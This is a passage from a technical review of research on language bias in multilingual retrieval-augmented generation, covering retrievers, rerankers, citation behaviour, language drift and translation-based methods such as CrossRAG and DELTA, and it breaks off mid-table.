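They searched this collection with multilingual-e5-large, another widely used embedding model. For Chinese questions, an average of about 17 of the top 20 passages were wrong. Nearly all of these wrong passages were in Chinese, and almost none were in English. The retriever ranked irrelevant Chinese passages above correct ones in other languages. This is strong evidence of a same-language preference and shows no sign of a general preference for English, though it covers only one model and one question language.

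Other models do much better. *SHIFT* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used passages from the same source in 14 languages and measured how many of the correct passages in a different language from the question reached the top 20.

| Language of the question | multilingual-e5-large (%) | BGE-M3 (%) | gte-Qwen2 1.5B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.8 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| Chinese | 19.5 | 81.3 | 86.7 |
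| Vietnamese | 55.1 | 82.8 | 62.9 |
| Hindi | 48.2 | 76.4 | 46.6 |

All three models did best with English questions, which is consistent with uneven training. But results for Chinese varied widely depending on the model, so a finding about "multilingual retrievers" may hold only for the one tested. A model that works well in one language can also do badly in another, as gte-Qwen2 did in Hindi.

Jang and colleagues also propose a correction that needs no new training. They take many pairs of passages that are translations of each other and compare their embeddings. The average difference between a passage in language ℓ and its equivalent in the question's language is

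$$V_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z_i^{\ell}-z_i^{\text{question language}}\right)$$

where z is an embedding and N is the number of pairs. Subtracting all or part of V from every passage in that language moves those passages closer to the questions. With multilingual-e5-large, the share of correct foreign passages found for Chinese questions rose from 19.5% to 80.2%. With BGE-M3, it rose only from 81.3% to 81.8%, since there was little to correct.

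The correction requires translated text in each language, and the researchers used 533,000 machine-translated passages. They would also have to recalculate the differences for each new question language. They tested Hindi, Vietnamese and Indonesian, but no language with very little digital text.

Removing the same-language preference might even harm answers to regional questions. In these tests, a passage's language shouldn't matter because every version contains the same facts. But if someone asks in Amharic about a local custom, an Amharic source is more likely to have the answer than an English one, so a preference for Amharic would partly make up for the small size of the Amharic collection.

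### What the reranker keeps

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Languages Matter* that the reranker discards useful passages because of their language. They tested the same *MKQA* questions in 13 languages, using BGE-M3 to retrieve Wikipedia passages and a reranker to cut 50 of them to five. The main rerankers were Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B and BGE-Reranker-V2-M3, a companion to BGE-M3.

With the BGE reranker, most of the five selected passages were in English or the language of the question (more than 70% according to the paper's introduction, around 60% according to its results). In Park and Lee's very similar setup, those languages averaged about 45% of the 50 passages that BGE-M3 retrieved, so the selection is more concentrated in those languages than the pool it comes from. That alone doesn't prove the reranker is biased, because the best passages for questions from English speakers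 may well be in English.

#### The "oracle" comparison

To find out whether better passages were available, Wang and colleagues sorted the 50 passages by language. The reranker chose up to five from each language, and the answering model wrote a separate answer from each set. The researchers then kept the highest-scoring answer. They call this an estimated oracle, because choosing the best answer requires knowing the correct one.

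They scored the answers by character 3-gram recall, the share of the three-letter sequences in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. "Iran", for example, contains two, "Ira" and "ran". The table shows the results for two answering models, averaged over the 13 languages.

| Answering model | BGE reranker (%) | Qwen3 reranker (%) | Oracle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.9 | 47.1 | 63.6 |
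| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.7 | 44.9 | 61.3 |

For Llama with the BGE reranker, the gap is 14.7 points. The researchers attribute it to language bias, but taking the best of several answers raises the score by itself. If a model answers three times, with an independent 50% chance of being right each time, at least one answer will be right 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³), even if all three sets of passages are equally good. Real answers to the same question are less independent, so the boost should be smaller, but the results don't show how much of the 14.7 points it explains. A fairer comparison would divide the passages into the same number of random groups and take the best answer from those.

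The paper also reports that the passages behind the best answers were spread across many languages. This finding also depends on the method, which splits credit equally among languages that tie for the best answer. A question that the model can answer from any set of passages, or from memory, therefore makes the useful evidence look evenly spread.

One of the paper's examples asks who plays the blue lady in the film *The Fifth Element*. The model answered Milla Jovovich, the film's star, but the right answer is Maïwenn, who plays a blue alien singer. A German passage with her name ranked tenth, too low for the model to receive it. The paper attributes the error to language bias, but the five passages the model did receive were in Spanish, English, Italian, Russian and Chinese, and all were general descriptions of the film and its production. The reranker seems to have chosen passages about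 the right subject that lacked the answer, as in the invented Ethiopian football example earlier.

The oracle shows that the 50 passages often contained enough to produce a better answer than the system gave. The rerankers' scores were a poor guide to which passages would help. Their correlation with answer quality was below 0.2 for every combination of reranker and answering model.

#### Training a reranker on useful passages

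Wang and colleagues trained the rerankers to prefer passages that lead to correct answers, whatever language the passages are in. Their method, LAURA (Language-Agnostic Utility-driven Reranker Alignment), uses *MKQA* questions that aren't in the test set.

For each question, the system retrieves 100 passages and keeps up to five in each language, so that small languages aren't crowded out at the start. Four language models answer from each language's passages. For the languages with the best average results, the models then answer again using one passage at a time. A passage counts as useful if the answers based on it have an average 3-gram recall above 0.8.

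The reranker then learns to score a useful passage above others from the same search. For a useful passage d⁺ and a list D that contains it along with some passages that weren't selected, training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-s(q,d^{+})+\log\sum_{d\in D}e^{\,s(q,d)}$$

where s(q,d) is the reranker's score for passage d and question q. If the useful passage scores 2 and the only other one scores 1, the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, it is about 1.31, so training pushes the useful passage up. Nothing in the formula refers to language.

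The next table shows how training affected each reranker. The middle column measures how far the language mix of the selected passages was from the oracle's, where 0 means the two mixes were identical.

| Reranker | Distance from the oracle's mix | Llama 3.1 8B's score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BGE | 0.203 before, 0.090 after | 48.9 before, 49.9 after |
| Qwen3 | 0.141 before, 0.129 after | 47.1 before, 49.2 after |

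The improvement in answers was small. For the BGE reranker, it was 1 point, or about 7% of the gap to the oracle. Training on general multilingual search data or on the reranker's own top choices produced no improvement, so the way LAURA selects its examples seems to matter.

The results for the two rerankers also suggest that language bias may not be the main problem. The BGE reranker moved the mix of languages more than halfway to the oracle's but improved answers by only 1 point, while the Qwen3 reranker barely changed the mix and improved answers by 2.1 points. More accurate selection of passages that contain an answer may have helped more than a better balance of languages.

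The languages with the lowest scores gained the least. Average scores across both rerankers and both answering models rose from 63.1% to 65.9% for Portuguese and from 55.1% to 57.8% for Finnish. Thai rose from 24.2% to 24.9%, and Korean fell from 25.0% to 24.8%. The small changes for Korean, Japanese and Chinese could easily be due to chance. Low scores in these languages may depend more on how well the answering models handle the languages than on which passages the models receive.

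### How far the two 2026 papers disagree

Both papers find that systems favour documents in the language of the question. Park and colleagues say English documents rank highly mainly because they contain the answers, whereas Wang and colleagues say rerankers select too many English documents and pass over good evidence in other languages.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team counts as evidence. Park and colleagues count one particular page, or its linked equivalent in another language, as the gold document. Wang and colleagues credit any set of passages that leads to a good answer. A German article that also names the actress in *The Fifth Element* can therefore help in Wang and colleagues' study without counting as gold in Park and colleagues'. So 73% of the questions can have a gold document in English while useful passages also exist in many other languages.

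The papers also examine different steps. A retriever with little preference for English could still pass its results to a reranker with a strong one. But Wang and colleagues don't adjust for where the answers are, so their language shares can't prove that the reranker prefers English. Park and colleagues' regression may also remove some real preference. The evidence for a same-language preference is much stronger than the evidence for or against a separate preference for English.

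Neither paper tests the questions where the problem is likely to be worst. The *MKQA* questions came from English speakers, and none of the 13 languages has as little digital text as Amharic or Swahili. A better test would use questions that people in a region actually ask, with gold documents from local sources, and add growing numbers of English passages on similar subjects. If the local documents fell in the ranking, the English passages would clearly be displacing them wrongly.

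Someone in Addis Ababa who asks in Amharic may get some help from the retriever's preference for documents in the language of the query. If they ask in English, that preference favours English documents, as do the size of the English collection and the training of the embedding model.

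## How the answering model uses sources in different languages

Even when an Amharic passage with the right answer is among the five that reach the answering model, the model may rely on an English passage, or use the Amharic one but reply in English. If the passages contradict each other, it also has to choose between them. Researchers study these problems by giving the model passages they have selected, so that a poor search can't affect the result.

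### Changing only the document's language

Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, tested whether models overlook a document because of its language. They kept the document's content the same, changed its language, and checked whether the model still cited it. The test has four steps:

1. The researchers took 270 English questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", each with a few relevant English documents (3.5 on average). Google Translate turned the documents into eight other languages.
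2. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short answer to each question from the English documents, citing a document for each sentence.
3. Three other models picked the document that best supported each sentence, and a classifier checked that the sentence followed from the cited document. This left 792 sentences with reliable citations.
4. The model being tested received the question, the documents and one of these sentences, followed by an open bracket. It passed if its most likely next output was the number of the right document.

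In the main test, only the cited document changed language. Everything else stayed in English. For a language ℓ, the effect is

$$\Delta(\ell)=\text{Acc}(\ell)-\text{Acc}(\text{English})$$

where Acc is the percentage of sentences for which the model gave the right number.

| Model | English document (%) | Spanish (%) | Bengali (%) | Swahili (%) | Δ for Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4 | 62.1 | 56.6 | 53.0 | −14.4 |
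| Qwen3 8B | 62.6 | 51.9 | 41.3 | 30.4 | −32.2 |
| Aya 23 8B | 60.0 | 49.1 | 27.2 | 22.4 | −37.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 83.0 | 77.4 | 65.4 | 54.7 | −28.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86.2 | 80.2 | 77.9 | 74.0 | −12.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.9 | 76.0 | 68.8 | 67.3 | −18.6 |

Every model was most accurate with the English version, and the average drop in accuracy was about three times as large for Swahili as for Spanish. Aya 23 doesn't officially support Swahili, but both Qwen3 models do, and their accuracy still fell by around 30 points.

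Some of the incorrect citations were not document numbers. When the researchers allowed only valid numbers, Aya 23's accuracy with English documents rose from 60.0% to 81.7%, but its accuracy with Swahili documents was still 34.5 points lower. They also hid parts of the documents to estimate how much each document influenced the text a model wrote. The cited document had the most influence when it was in English, so the language of a document affected the text as well as the choice of citation.

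For all six models, the gap between English and the other languages was widest when the cited document was in the middle of the prompt. Putting a local document first might therefore help.

### Asking in another language

Ki and colleagues then translated the questions and had o3 write the cited sentences in the same language. In 28 of the 48 model-language combinations, accuracy was highest when the cited document was in the question's language and the other documents were in English. On Swahili questions, Gemma 3 27B scored 89.6% with this mix and 83.6% when every document was in English. A lone Swahili document is therefore at a disadvantage when the user asks in English, but often has an advantage when they ask in Swahili.

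These results may be weaker evidence of a preference than the paper suggests. In both tests, the favoured document was in the same language as the sentence that needed a citation. o3 wrote each sentence from documents in that language, so the sentence and the favoured document probably share names and phrases that translation changes. A model that only matched words would produce the same pattern. The researchers checked that the translated documents were about as close in meaning to the English question as the originals were, but this doesn't show how closely the translations matched the sentence.

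Developers need to know which problem a model has, because one that can't match Swahili text to an English sentence needs better training in Swahili, not a correction for bias. In either case, someone in Nairobi who asks in English is less likely to see the Swahili source cited.

### When the English document is irrelevant

Real searches also return documents on the right subject that don't contain the answer. To imitate this, Ki and colleagues took 231 English questions from MIRACL, the dataset of native speakers' questions described earlier, and gave the models one relevant and one irrelevant document for each question. The table shows how often each model cited the relevant document.

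| Model | Both in English (%) | Relevant in Swahili, irrelevant in English (%) | Relevant in English, irrelevant in Swahili (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.4 | 97.4 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.1 | 71.0 | 91.3 |
| Aya 23 8B | 73.6 | 56.7 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 96.1 | 89.6 | 97.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.4 | 88.7 | 96.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.4 | 96.1 | 97.8 |

Five of the six models did worse when the relevant document was in Swahili and the irrelevant one in English. Across all eight languages, accuracy fell in 41 of 48 cases. One question asked for the length of the Omo River in Ethiopia. The relevant document, translated into Korean, gave the length as 760 kilometres, but the model cited an English document about the tributaries that form the river.

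The paper's claim that models "frequently" cite irrelevant English documents is too strong for the better ones. Gemma 3 27B's drop of 5.7 points is about 13 of the 231 questions, and Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better with the Swahili document. The test is easier than a real prompt, though, because the model chooses between only two documents.

For non-English questions, accuracy was generally lowest when the relevant document was in English and the irrelevant one was in the question's language, most clearly for Bengali and Swahili. An irrelevant page in the local language can therefore distract a model from a relevant English source. An English page can also distract it from a relevant local one.

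### What machine translation does to the results

The non-English documents in these tests came from Google Translate. If a translation garbled a fact, the document would be harder to cite, and this would look like a preference for English. But Ki and colleagues found almost no correlation between a document's estimated translation quality and whether models cited it correctly.

But the gaps mostly grew when the main test was repeated with another translation model, TowerInstruct 7B. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy fell from 74.0% to 48.9% with Swahili documents, and from 78.4% to 26.4% with Arabic ones. TowerInstruct's Arabic translations had much lower estimated quality than Google's. Translation quality can clearly affect the results, so the 12-to-38-point range for Swahili is specific to one translator.

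Documents that people wrote in each language are a better guide to how models treat local sources. The researchers took 100 MIRACL questions in each of the eight languages and compared each cited original passage with its English translation. The original did better in all 48 combinations of model and language. With Swahili questions, Gemma 3 27B scored 74.6% with the Swahili passage and 58.7% with the English version. Here, a bad translation would lower the English score instead, so part of this gap may also come from the translator.

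### Understanding a passage and writing the answer

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2025), in *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried to separate a model's ability to understand a passage in another language from its ability to write the answer in the right language. They tested Aya Expanse 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B on three datasets covering 48 languages.

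On multiple-choice questions, where a model only has to give a letter, a passage containing the answer helped about equally whether it was in the question's language or another. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored 61.1% with no passage, 66.0% with one in the same language and 66.2% with one in a different language. When the models had to write out an answer, passages in other languages helped less, partly because the models often gave the right answer in the wrong language. On *MKQA*, the gap almost disappeared once the researchers counted those answers as correct.

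This may not conflict with the large drops for Swahili documents, because the passages here came from whichever Wikipedia editions contained the answer, and most were probably in languages with large editions. For 91% of the Yoruba multiple-choice questions, only passages in other languages contained the answer. The result suggests that a model can answer a Yoruba question from a French passage, but it is little evidence of how well a model reads Yoruba.

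Distracting passages did more harm than passages in another language. On *MKQA*, Aya Expanse 8B answered 41.4% of questions correctly without passages and 71.1% with one good passage in another language. Adding three distractors, passages on the same subject that lacked the answer, reduced this to 47.0% when they were in the question's language and 47.7% when they were in other languages. Across the four models, three distractors in the question's language removed 59% to 81% of the good passage's benefit. Retrieving one local document is therefore of limited use if the other four passages in the prompt only look relevant.

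### Answers that drift into English

In *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Xu and Xie (2025) measured how often models answer in the wrong language. They translated three question-answering datasets into English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian, and people checked the translations. They kept the question, instructions and four worked examples in the language the answer should be in, and varied only the language of the passages.

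On one dataset, Llama 3 8B answered Chinese questions in Chinese 92.0% of the time when the passages were in Chinese and 68.4% of the time when they were in English. The rates were 77.7% with Arabic passages and 79.5% with Russian ones, but most of the answers in the wrong language were still in English. The model seems to fall back on English whatever language the passages are in. It often started its reasoning in the right language and switched partway through.

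The researchers' figures only partly support their claim that the models understood the passages and failed only to stay in the right language. With English passages, the Chinese answers' average BLEU score, which measures overlap with the reference answers (1 is a perfect match), fell from 0.212 to 0.086. Translating the answers that were in the wrong language back into Chinese raised the score to 0.135, recovering about 40% of the loss. Translation errors may explain some of the rest, but the models probably also used the English passages less well.

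The proposed correction changes the scores a model gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If z is the original score, the new one is

$$\tilde z=\begin{cases}1.1\,z & \text{for tokens in the wanted language}\\ z & \text{for digits and punctuation}\\ 0.9\,z & \text{for tokens in other languages}\end{cases}$$

If an English token scores 10.5 and a Chinese token scores 10, the model would normally pick the English one. The change lowers the English score to 9.45 and raises the Chinese score to 11, so the model picks the Chinese token instead. When the passages were in English, this raised the share of answers in Chinese from 68.4% to 90.6%, and BLEU rose to 0.155. Banning other languages worked less well because it cut the model's reasoning short.

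The method depends on identifying the language of each token. This is fairly easy for Chinese, Arabic and Russian, which don't share an alphabet with English, and it should be for Amharic too. Swahili, Hausa and Oromo use the Latin alphabet, so many of their tokens also appear in English words, and the correction may work less well for them.

### Whether similar answers reveal a preference

Park and Lee also concluded that answering models prefer languages written in the Latin alphabet. They gave Aya Expanse 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini the same question and passages, and had each model answer in eight languages. They then measured how similar the answers were with an embedding model. A language's preference score was the average similarity between the answer in that language and the others. English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish scored higher than Korean, Chinese and Japanese.

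This measures how much the answers resemble one another, not which passages the model used. The choice of languages also favours the Latin alphabet, since five of the eight use it. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 between any two answers in Latin-script languages and 0.8 between every other pair. English would then average (4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.8)/7, or about 0.86, while Korean would average 0.80, even if the model had used the same passage every time. This test therefore can't establish the finding, though it may be true.

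A better approach is to vary the language of the passages. When Park and Lee put all the passages into one language, the four models they tested answered Korean and Chinese questions best when that language was the question's own rather than English.

### When sources disagree

Retrieved passages can also contradict each other. For example, an English article and a local one may give different dates for the same event, and the model then has to pick one or report both.

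*Not All Languages are Equal* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) created conflicts between documents in different languages by altering Wikipedia articles to describe invented events in the 22nd century, so that models couldn't rely on memory. Each model received eight documents in random order, each in a different language and with a different answer. Most of the six models, which included GPT-4o and Qwen2 72B, chose the English document's answer most often. GPT-4o spread its choices most evenly across languages.

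*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested newer models with pairs of conflicting statements, swapping which statement was in which language. GPT-5-mini chose English over another language because of the language itself 221 times, compared with 38 times for Russian. The maximum for any two languages was 1,200, so language decided only a minority of the choices. Several models also clearly favoured statements in the prompt's language.

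The language of the question seems to matter most when sources conflict. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) compared facts found in only one language with facts on which English and non-English sources disagreed. The question's language made little difference to the answers in the first case and a large difference in the second. Its effect on the probability a model gave to an answer was larger for languages with fewer resources. For Bengali, the gap in probability was 18.3% without a conflict and 28.0% with one, compared with 8.4% and 12.6% for French. The 18.3% gap suggests that a Bengali source may be at some disadvantage with an English question even when nothing contradicts it.

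### Territorial disputes in 49 languages

Researchers created or selected the conflicts in these experiments, whereas BordIRlines, a test from *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024), uses real disputes. It has 720 multiple-choice questions, in English and the claimants' languages, about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. For each question, a retriever finds ten passages from Wikipedia articles about the territory and its claimants.

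The researchers compared several ways of choosing the languages to search. For a question in Spanish about Ceuta, a Spanish city on the African coast that Morocco claims, the relevant languages are Spanish, Arabic and English. They measured consistency by comparing each model's answers to the same question in different languages. If a model answers "Spain" in Spanish and English but "Morocco" in Arabic, one of the three pairs of answers matches, so the score is 33%.

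| Passages from | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-4o-mini (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) | Command R 35B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 82.7 | 78.6 | 70.6 | 66.4 |
| The question's language | 76.9 | 72.9 | 70.9 | 75.2 |
| The question's language and English | 83.2 | 77.5 | 75.8 | 84.6 |
| All relevant languages | 85.2 | 77.9 | 74.3 | 83.6 |
| English only | 90.1 | 86.6 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| A language other than the question's | 78.7 | 70.6 | 70.3 | 79.3 |

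All four models gave more consistent answers when the search covered all the relevant languages than when it covered only the question's language. This is probably because a Spanish speaker and an Arabic speaker get entirely different passages when each search covers only one language, but many of the same passages when they search a shared collection. English-only search increases this overlap, and it was the most consistent option for three of the four models. The paper emphasises the benefit of diverse perspectives, but the higher consistency scores seem to come mainly from giving everyone the same evidence.

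Diversity did more to make answers consistent across languages. The researchers checked whether models named a territory's controlling country more often in that country's language than in the other claimants' languages. GPT-4o did so 14.3% more often without search, 10.9% with English passages, and 2.4% with passages in all the relevant languages. But for Llama 3 8B, English-only search reduced the difference most, apart from a setup that deliberately used another language's passages. That setup reversed the difference, from 25.4% to −9.0%, which shows how strongly the passages can influence the answer.

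A model's answer can change with the language of the question, even when the evidence is identical. The Spratly Islands, in the South China Sea, have six claimants. Given the same neutral English passage, GPT-4o chose Vietnam when asked in Vietnamese and China when asked in Chinese, and it justified both choices from the documents.

#### Which documents the model cited

Li, Luo and colleagues also had GPT-4o cite its sources when the search covered all the relevant languages. For low-resource languages, passages in the question's language made up about 28% of those retrieved but about 36% of the citations, so the model cited them somewhat more than their number would suggest. For high-resource languages, the shares were about 33% and 36%.

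The share of citations in the question's language varied much more among low-resource languages (0% to 100%) than among high-resource ones (about 20% to 60%). The paper describes this as a sign that models treat low-resource languages less predictably. However, many of these languages have very few questions. Haitian Creole and Shona have one territory each, Tigrinya three and Somali four. With so little data, extreme values would be common even if the model treated every language alike.

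### When answers should match across languages

A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. Without search, Llama 3 1B scored 93.5% for consistency on BordIRlines, but its English answers matched the reference only 42.9% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

The model should give the same answer in every language when the answer doesn't depend on who is asking. It should give the same length for the Omo River in Amharic, Oromo and English, and the same meaning for a local festival, even if only an Amharic source explains it. If sources disagree about such a fact, the model should consider which is more recent and closer to the evidence, whatever its language.

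For region-conditional questions, the answer should depend on the user's country, not the language of the question. People in Spain should get the same emergency number whether they ask in Spanish, Catalan or Arabic, while a Spanish speaker in Mexico should get Mexico's. A fair test would therefore vary the language and the country separately. BordIRlines doesn't do this, because its questions don't say where the user is.

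BordIRlines makes the model choose one country for each disputed territory, but an explanation of who controls the territory, who else claims it and which sources support each claim would usually be more useful to someone asking about Ceuta or the Spratly Islands. That explanation could be the same in every language.

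## Translating the question or the documents

Translation can reduce two problems from the previous sections: retrievers match texts poorly across languages, and models switch to English in their answers. A developer can translate the question before the search (English pivoting) or the retrieved documents after it (CrossRAG).

English pivoting takes little computation because the system translates only the question, but a mistake in the translation changes the search. An Amharic question about a kebele, the lowest level of local government in Ethiopia, might become a question about a "neighbourhood" and retrieve pages about house prices. CrossRAG searches with the user's own words and translates the retrieved passages, so translation errors affect the evidence instead. It also translates far more text. In the data that Park and colleagues used, a typical English question has 43 characters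 and a typical English Wikipedia passage has 624, so five passages contain about 70 times as much text as the question.

The Spanish question about variations on "Campanita del lugar" shows the difference. It comes from *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Question Answering Task* (Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch, 2026), the published version of their study. "Campanita" means "little bell" but is also a Spanish name for Tinker Bell. Google Translate chose Tinker Bell, so the English search missed Mozart.

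Now suppose the system searches with the Spanish question and finds a Spanish passage saying that Mozart wrote variations on the tune. If Google Translate makes the same mistake in the passage, the model receives a translation saying that Mozart wrote variations on "Tinkerbell of the Place". The tune's name is wrong, but the passage still contains the answer. If the user had asked which tune Mozart used, the same mistake would have made the answer wrong. Translating documents is therefore riskiest when the answer is a local term.

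### What English pivoting gains

Park and colleagues compared *MKQA* questions in their original language with English translations, using only the questions that have gold documents. The table shows how often the gold page was among the top 50 results, and how well Qwen3-235B's answers matched the references on the three-letter measure used in the reranker tests.

| Language | Gold page found: original question (%) | Gold page found: English question (%) | Answer score: original question (%) | Answer score: English question (%) |
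|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 15.6 | 24.8 | 40.1 | 54.6 |
| Chinese | 16.5 | 26.5 | 37.5 | 59.5 |
| Thai | 21.9 | 27.6 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| Arabic | 13.4 | 23.6 | 47.8 | 55.1 |
| German | 21.6 | 26.4 | 63.8 | 60.7 |

The test favours English pivoting because most of its gold pages are in English. The questions were also originally written in English, so translating them back can restore something close to the original wording, and they contain few local terms that translation could lose.

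Better retrieval doesn't fully explain the higher answer scores. For Thai, the system found the gold page 5.7 percentage points more often, but the answer score rose by 19.7 points. For German, it found more gold pages but gave worse answers. Scores may also have risen because the model answered the translated questions in English. According to the paper's appendix, the answer prompt enforces English output, but the template has a slot for the language and the Korean examples have Korean answers. If the researchers compared English answers with English references, part of the gain would come from the scoring, because a Thai or Korean answer can lose points for spelling a foreign name differently.

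### African languages

*AfriQA* (Ogundepo, Gwadabe and colleagues, 2023) provides more relevant evidence for low-resource languages. Native speakers of ten African languages wrote over 12,000 questions, mostly on topics linked to Africa. The researchers translated the questions into English, or into French for Fon and Wolof, and searched Wikipedia in that language. The table shows how often the top ten passages contained the answer. All results use the same embedding retriever. NLLB is an open translation model that covers all ten languages.

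| Language | Human translation (%) | Google Translate (%) | NLLB (%) | No translation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.9 | 60.9 | 58.3 | 20.9 |
| Hausa | 65.7 | 60.3 | 59.7 | 13.7 |
| Yoruba | 66.6 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 21.4 |
| Bemba | 67.5 | not available | 59.8 | 14.7 |
| Wolof | 67.7 | not available | 36.5 | 13.8 |

Machine translation helped in every language, and for Swahili it did almost as well as human translation. For Wolof, it missed nearly half of what human translation found. How much pivoting helps therefore depends on how good the translation is for that language. The retriever was built on an older multilingual model, so newer ones would probably do better without translation. The machine translations came from Google Translate in February 2023, and it has changed since then.

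### Keeping the original question for the answering model

A translation that helps the search may not help the model answer. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) gave about 80 models multiple-choice questions about local culture in 13 languages and in English translation, without retrieval. In Telugu and Nepali, the models did worse than in English by an average of 0.27 on a log-odds scale. A difference of that size would reduce a 50% chance of answering correctly in English to about 43%. In Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and French, the models did better than in English by an average of 0.22 on the same scale.

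The commercial models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) usually did better in the local language. In *CulturALL* (2026), a test in 14 languages, models also scored lower on English translations than on the originals.

English gave better results on culture-neutral questions in almost every case. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models access local knowledge more easily in the local language, but that weak language skills often hide this advantage. However, the neutral questions were originally in English and the cultural ones in the local language. Translation losses would lower the local-language scores on the neutral questions and the English scores on the cultural ones, which could produce much of the same pattern.

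In either case, a system can use the English translation only for searching and give the answering model the user's original question. This preserves the local terms at the answering stage and may improve a strong model's answer.

### CrossRAG

Ranaldi and colleagues tested CrossRAG on *MKQA* and two other datasets, which together cover 16 languages, including Bengali, Telugu, Hindi and Thai, but none from sub-Saharan Africa. They translated the retrieved passages with Google Translate and required the model to answer in the language of the question.

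The table shows the average *MKQA* scores for the group of languages that the researchers call low-resource, using the same three-letter measure.

| Method | GPT-4o (%) | Command R 35B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 30.3 | 31.8 | 30.9 |
| English pivoting | 38.3 | 31.0 | 29.5 |
| Search in the question's language | 38.0 | 35.1 | 33.5 |
| Pooled index, no translation | 45.4 | 45.8 | 43.6 |
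| CrossRAG | 47.9 | 51.1 | 51.0 |

For Command R and Llama, English pivoting scored slightly worse than not searching at all. Most of CrossRAG's advantage over English pivoting comes from searching many languages, since the pooled index without translation already scored far higher than pivoting. Translating the passages added another 2.5 to 7.4 points.

One Korean question asked who made the song "Barbie Girl". The five passages included an English one that named the group Aqua and Korean ones about Barbie films. Llama 3 8B gave a confused answer about the songs in one of the films, attributing them to Mozart. With CrossRAG, it answered Aqua.

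CrossRAG probably helped mainly because Llama and Command R used the evidence better when it was in English. It also produced more answers in the right language, but when the researchers translated all the answers into English before scoring them, it still led the untranslated pooled index in low-resource languages by 7.5 points for Llama and 5.7 for Command R.

Translating with GPT-4o instead of Google Translate raised accuracy by 1.3 to 3.5 points for CrossRAG and by 0.1 to 1.8 points for English pivoting. Translating passages into a language similar to the question's worked less well than translating them into English. For Finnish questions, GPT-4o scored 65.3% with passages in English, 60.4% with untranslated passages and 55.2% with passages in Russian, which the researchers chose for its grammatical similarities to Finnish.

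Some of these "low-resource" languages have considerable resources. The Wikipedia collection had 272,000 Finnish passages and 124,000 Telugu ones, and Google Translate handles both languages fairly well. A system for Oromo would have fewer local-language passages to retrieve and probably a worse translator.

### Marking doubtful translations

Translated passages can look fluent but be wrong. *Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system* gives several examples from NLLB. One English passage said that people sometimes use "Scandinavia" to mean the Nordic countries, although the terms are distinct within the region. The Korean translation kept only the second half, which removed the link between the two names. In a Chinese translation, the film title *Who Framed Roger Rabbit* became "Who fell into Roger's trap".

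Having a language model rewrite the translation can make matters worse. Park and Lee proposed a system that does this, in which the model sees the user's question as it rewrites. A Korean user asked when Gwisil Boksin, a seventh-century Korean general, died, and the search returned a passage about the British novelist Rumer Godden. The rewritten passage gave her date of death, 8 November 1998, as his, and the answering model repeated it. In a manual check of 1,855 passages, 214 (11.5%) included a name, place or date that had been added from the question and was not in the original passage.

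The proposed alternative, QTT-RAG, adds quality scores to translated passages without changing the translations. NLLB translates foreign passages into the question's language, and Llama 3.1 8B scores each translation from 0 to 5 for meaning, grammar and fluency. The answering model receives these scores with an instruction to give the most weight to passages originally in the question's language, then to the highest-scoring translations.

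On the Korean questions in *MKQA*, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 28.5% with untranslated passages to 33.4%, and Exaone 3.5 7.8B's from 33.4% to 40.0%. QTT-RAG scored highest with all six tested models on Korean questions, but with only three of them on Chinese questions.

The scores may not have caused these gains. Only 22.7% of the passages for Korean questions needed translation, and the instruction to prefer original Korean passages could have helped by itself. Giving the model random scores with the same instruction would separate the two effects, but the study didn't test this. The method also needs a model that can judge translations in the user's language, and Llama 3.1 8B is unlikely to do that well in Wolof or Oromo. A fluent translation can still name the wrong institution, so fluency is a poor guide to accuracy.

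### DELTA: searching with both wordings

A system can also use both the original question and its translation. Park and colleagues propose DELTA, which joins the two into a single search query. Qwen3-235B translates the question into English, and GPT-4o-mini adds likely Wikipedia titles and alternative names in both languages, plus a short hint about the place.

DELTA adjusts the balance by repeating text, which should pull the query's embedding towards the repeated words. A model judges whether the question is specific to a culture and gives its confidence c, from 0 to 1. The number of copies of each wording is then

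$$(\text{original},\ \text{English})=\begin{cases}(3,1) & \text{culture-specific and } c\ge 0.85\\ (2,1) & \text{culture-specific and } 0.6\le c<0.85\\ (1,2) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

One Korean question asked when South Korea last "had" the Olympics. The model classified it as culture-specific with 93% confidence, so the query contained the Korean wording three times and the English once. The top passage described the Games held in Seoul in 1988 and Pyeongchang in 2018, and the system correctly answered 2018. With only the English translation as the query, the system retrieved a passage about Korean athletes taking part in the Olympics and answered 1988.

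The next table averages the paper's scores over Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean, Spanish and Thai questions.

| Method | Qwen3-235B (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | DeepSeek V3.1 (%) |
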